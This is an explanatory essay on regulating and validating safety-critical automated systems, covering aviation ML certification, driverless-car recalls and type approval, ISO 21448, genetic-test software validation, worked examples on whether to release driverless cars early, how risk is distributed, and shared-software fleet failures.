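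The FAA worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers should work and too little on how to evaluate the finished model. The concern is reasonable because of underspecification, which means that one training process can produce both good and bad models. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also wants data that cover every valid input, so it shares EASA's interest in completeness.

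In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to bring their approval processes for new technology closer together (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common approach, manufacturers may have to do the same certification work twice.

### Approving cars or recalling them

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. The national regulator, NHTSA, usually steps in after a defect appears, and the company then recalls the cars. States can require permits, as California does.

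Recalls work best for faults that someone can describe, such as Waymo's cars driving into closed lanes. Koopman points out that regulators don't normally recall a car just because it crashes more than others. He imagines a city where every driverless car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become more dangerous, but there might be no specific defect to fix. An overall crash rate would reveal this problem, though it can hide the specific faults that recalls fix well.

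Many other countries approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, often under United Nations rules. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant human supervision. While active, a system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This is close to a legal definition of avoidable harm, and applying either one requires somebody to decide what was foreseeable.

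A UN working group completed a draft of broader rules for automated driving in January 2026, and governments plan to vote on it in June. The draft has one version for countries that approve cars in advance and another for countries, such as the United States, that let manufacturers certify their own. Manufacturers would have to present a structured safety argument, supported by audits and tests, and keep reporting on their cars after release.

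### Known and unknown dangers

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. As the National Academies explain, a system may work as intended but meet a situation beyond its abilities, or people may misuse it in foreseeable ways. The standard divides situations into four groups. For a car that has to recognise closed lanes, they might look like this:

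| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A layout of cones that the car has handled in tests | A layout that engineers know the car misreads |
| Unknown | An untested layout that the car would handle | An untested layout that the car would drive into |

Developers can deal with known dangers by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They look for unknown ones with simulations, track tests and road tests. Finding a danger doesn't make the car safer until somebody acts on it. Tesla knew about the danger of trailers crossing the car's path after the 2016 crash, and another driver died in the same way in 2019.

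ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which is why its test distances rely on the 3/p rule. It does not require a complete search of a stated space, which would leave no unknown dangers in that space. Requiring low risk is more realistic for public roads than requiring completeness, but as a result some dangers will first appear in traffic.

### Validating the software behind a genetic test

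In the United States, a company that sells a genetic test to laboratories generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a laboratory that develops a test for its own use generally doesn't. In 2024 the FDA tried to bring laboratories' own tests under its rules, but a federal court struck down the change in March 2025.

Those laboratories must still follow the federal laboratory rules, CLIA. Before reporting patients' results, they must establish the test's accuracy and precision, how reliably it detects what it should, and how well it avoids false alarms. The rules cover the test as a whole and give no separate method for validating a variant caller. But the College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, requires them to validate their analysis software and revalidate it after changes.

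Professional guidelines from 2017 recommend at least 59 samples for validating a cancer gene panel. If a test is right only 95% of the time, it will get 59 samples in a row right about 5% of the time. A laboratory with 59 correct results can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the test is right more than 95% of the time. But the choice of samples matters as much as their number, because a laboratory could have used 59 samples with no U2AF1 mutations and never noticed that the faulty reference genome hid that gene.

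The European Union treats diagnostic software as a medical device in its own right. Under rules that began to apply in May 2022, most human genetic tests belong to class C, the second highest of four risk classes, and an independent body must assess them before sale. The manufacturer has to show that the gene or variant is linked to the disease, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results are useful for patients. It must also verify and validate the software. Many older class C tests have until the end of 2028 to comply, and hospitals can make tests for their own use under lighter rules.

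These rules require evidence from real samples, not a search through every possible input. This suits a field where many errors come from the data and the reference genome.

### When delay costs lives

All this evidence takes time to collect, and people may die while they wait for a safer system. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

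Their model calculated road deaths in hundreds of possible futures. These futures differed in how quickly people adopted the cars, how quickly the cars improved, and how long it took to reach the stricter targets. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

The model dates from 2017, before any company had an extensive record of driverless operation. Waymo's injury crash rate is already more than 75% below that of human drivers in the cities where it operates, so the choice between a 10% and a 75% safety threshold now matters more for newer companies and unfamiliar places.

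A small example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and that on release driverless cars immediately take over all driving. Over ten years, human driving would cause 1,000 deaths. Three other possibilities are:

| Policy | Deaths in years 1–3 | Deaths in years 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now at 20% safer, with no improvement | 240 | 560 | 800 |
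| Wait three years, then release at 50% safer | 300 | 350 | 650 |
| Release now at 20% safer, reaching 50% after three years | 240 | 350 | 590 |

Waiting is better than the first policy but worse than the third. Both of those policies release the same car on the same day, so whether to wait depends on what happens to the car after release.

If the released car takes T years to become 50% safer, the total number of deaths is 80T + 50(10 − T), or 500 + 30T. When T is five, this equals the 650 deaths from waiting. Early release therefore saves lives if it slows improvement by less than two years, for example because the company spends its time expanding instead of fixing faults. The case for release is stronger if driving on public roads is essential for improvement. If a car kept off the road needed six years to become 50% safer, waiting would result in 800 deaths, as many as releasing a car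 that never improves.

The evidence on whether using the cars makes them improve faster is mixed. Waymo discovered in real traffic that its cars had problems with school buses and closed lanes, and then changed its software, but more violations followed. Fixes also help little if the remaining surprises are of many different kinds, each of them rare. A regulator could reasonably ask for a Good-Turing estimate to check whether this is the case before accepting that early release will make the cars better.

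Learning from use also doesn't require releasing every car. Suppose driverless cars did 1% of the driving for three years, and this was enough to make them 50% safer. The total would be about 649 deaths, almost the same as for waiting. Full release would lead to 60 fewer deaths than waiting, but nearly everyone would have to switch to a car that is only 20% safer.

A regulator also can't be sure that the car is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing this from deaths alone would take 11 billion miles of driving. Suppose the car is equally likely to be 20% more dangerous, and that in either case it will be 50% safer after three years. Releasing it now leads to 590 deaths if it is safer and 710 if it is more dangerous. The average is 650, the same as waiting, so releasing it now makes sense only if the car is more likely to be safer than more dangerous.

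The case for release is stronger if the regulator can withdraw a bad car quickly. If the regulator notices the problem after one year and brings back human drivers until year four, a bad car leads to 670 deaths instead of 710. Release is then the better choice if the chance that the car is good exceeds 25%. Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the evidence a regulator would otherwise need before release, but only if the regulator acts on what it finds. One year is also optimistic, because chance could partly hide a difference of 20 deaths.

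### Who bears the risk

The total number of deaths doesn't show who dies. Koopman imagines driverless cars that eliminate all risk to their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians, who make up roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States. If nobody else died, the total would fall to about 21,000, just over half the present number, but pedestrians would face three times the risk from cars they hadn't chosen to use.

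He therefore wants driverless cars to pass several separate tests, and a good score on one can't make up for failing another. The cars should be no worse than human drivers overall, and they should not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group, break traffic rules without good reason or have known defects that remain unfixed.

This protects pedestrians better than a single total does, but a strict veto could also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car prevents 1,000 deaths a year among drivers and passengers but causes five more among cyclists. Refusing to release it would let 1,000 people die to save five, and the 1,000 didn't choose to be hit by human drivers either. It would be better to ask first whether the company can prevent the five deaths, for example by keeping the car off certain streets. In another of Koopman's examples, total deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every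 victim is a child hit at a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. That outcome is so hard to accept partly because the deaths look easy to prevent.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars that share software can all make the same one. Suppose 10,000 human drivers in a city have one injury crash a day between them. A driverless fleet of the same size could have the same average if it had no injury crashes for 99 days and then a shared fault caused 100 in one day. Hospitals could cope with one crash a day much more easily than with 100 in a day.

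The second pattern is also harder to detect. The fleet has about a 60% chance of getting through its first 50 days without a crash. If each car drives 50 miles a day, the fleet will have covered 25 million miles by then, and the 3/p rule would suggest fewer than one crash per 8 million miles. The true average is one per 500,000 miles. The rule fails because the miles are not independent. In effect, the city has tested the fleet on 50 days, and it would need about 300 days without a crash to be 95% confident that days with crashes come less than once in 100.

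Aviation has already had a disaster of this kind with conventional software. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same control software reacted to false sensor readings by pushing their noses down. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated all its driverless cars within two weeks after the school bus violations, and nobody could retrain every human driver that quickly. A company can limit the danger by installing each new version on a few cars first. If only 1% of the fleet in this example had the faulty version, there would be about one crash on the bad day instead of 100. But the fault would show up only on such a day, so a week-long trial would probably miss it.
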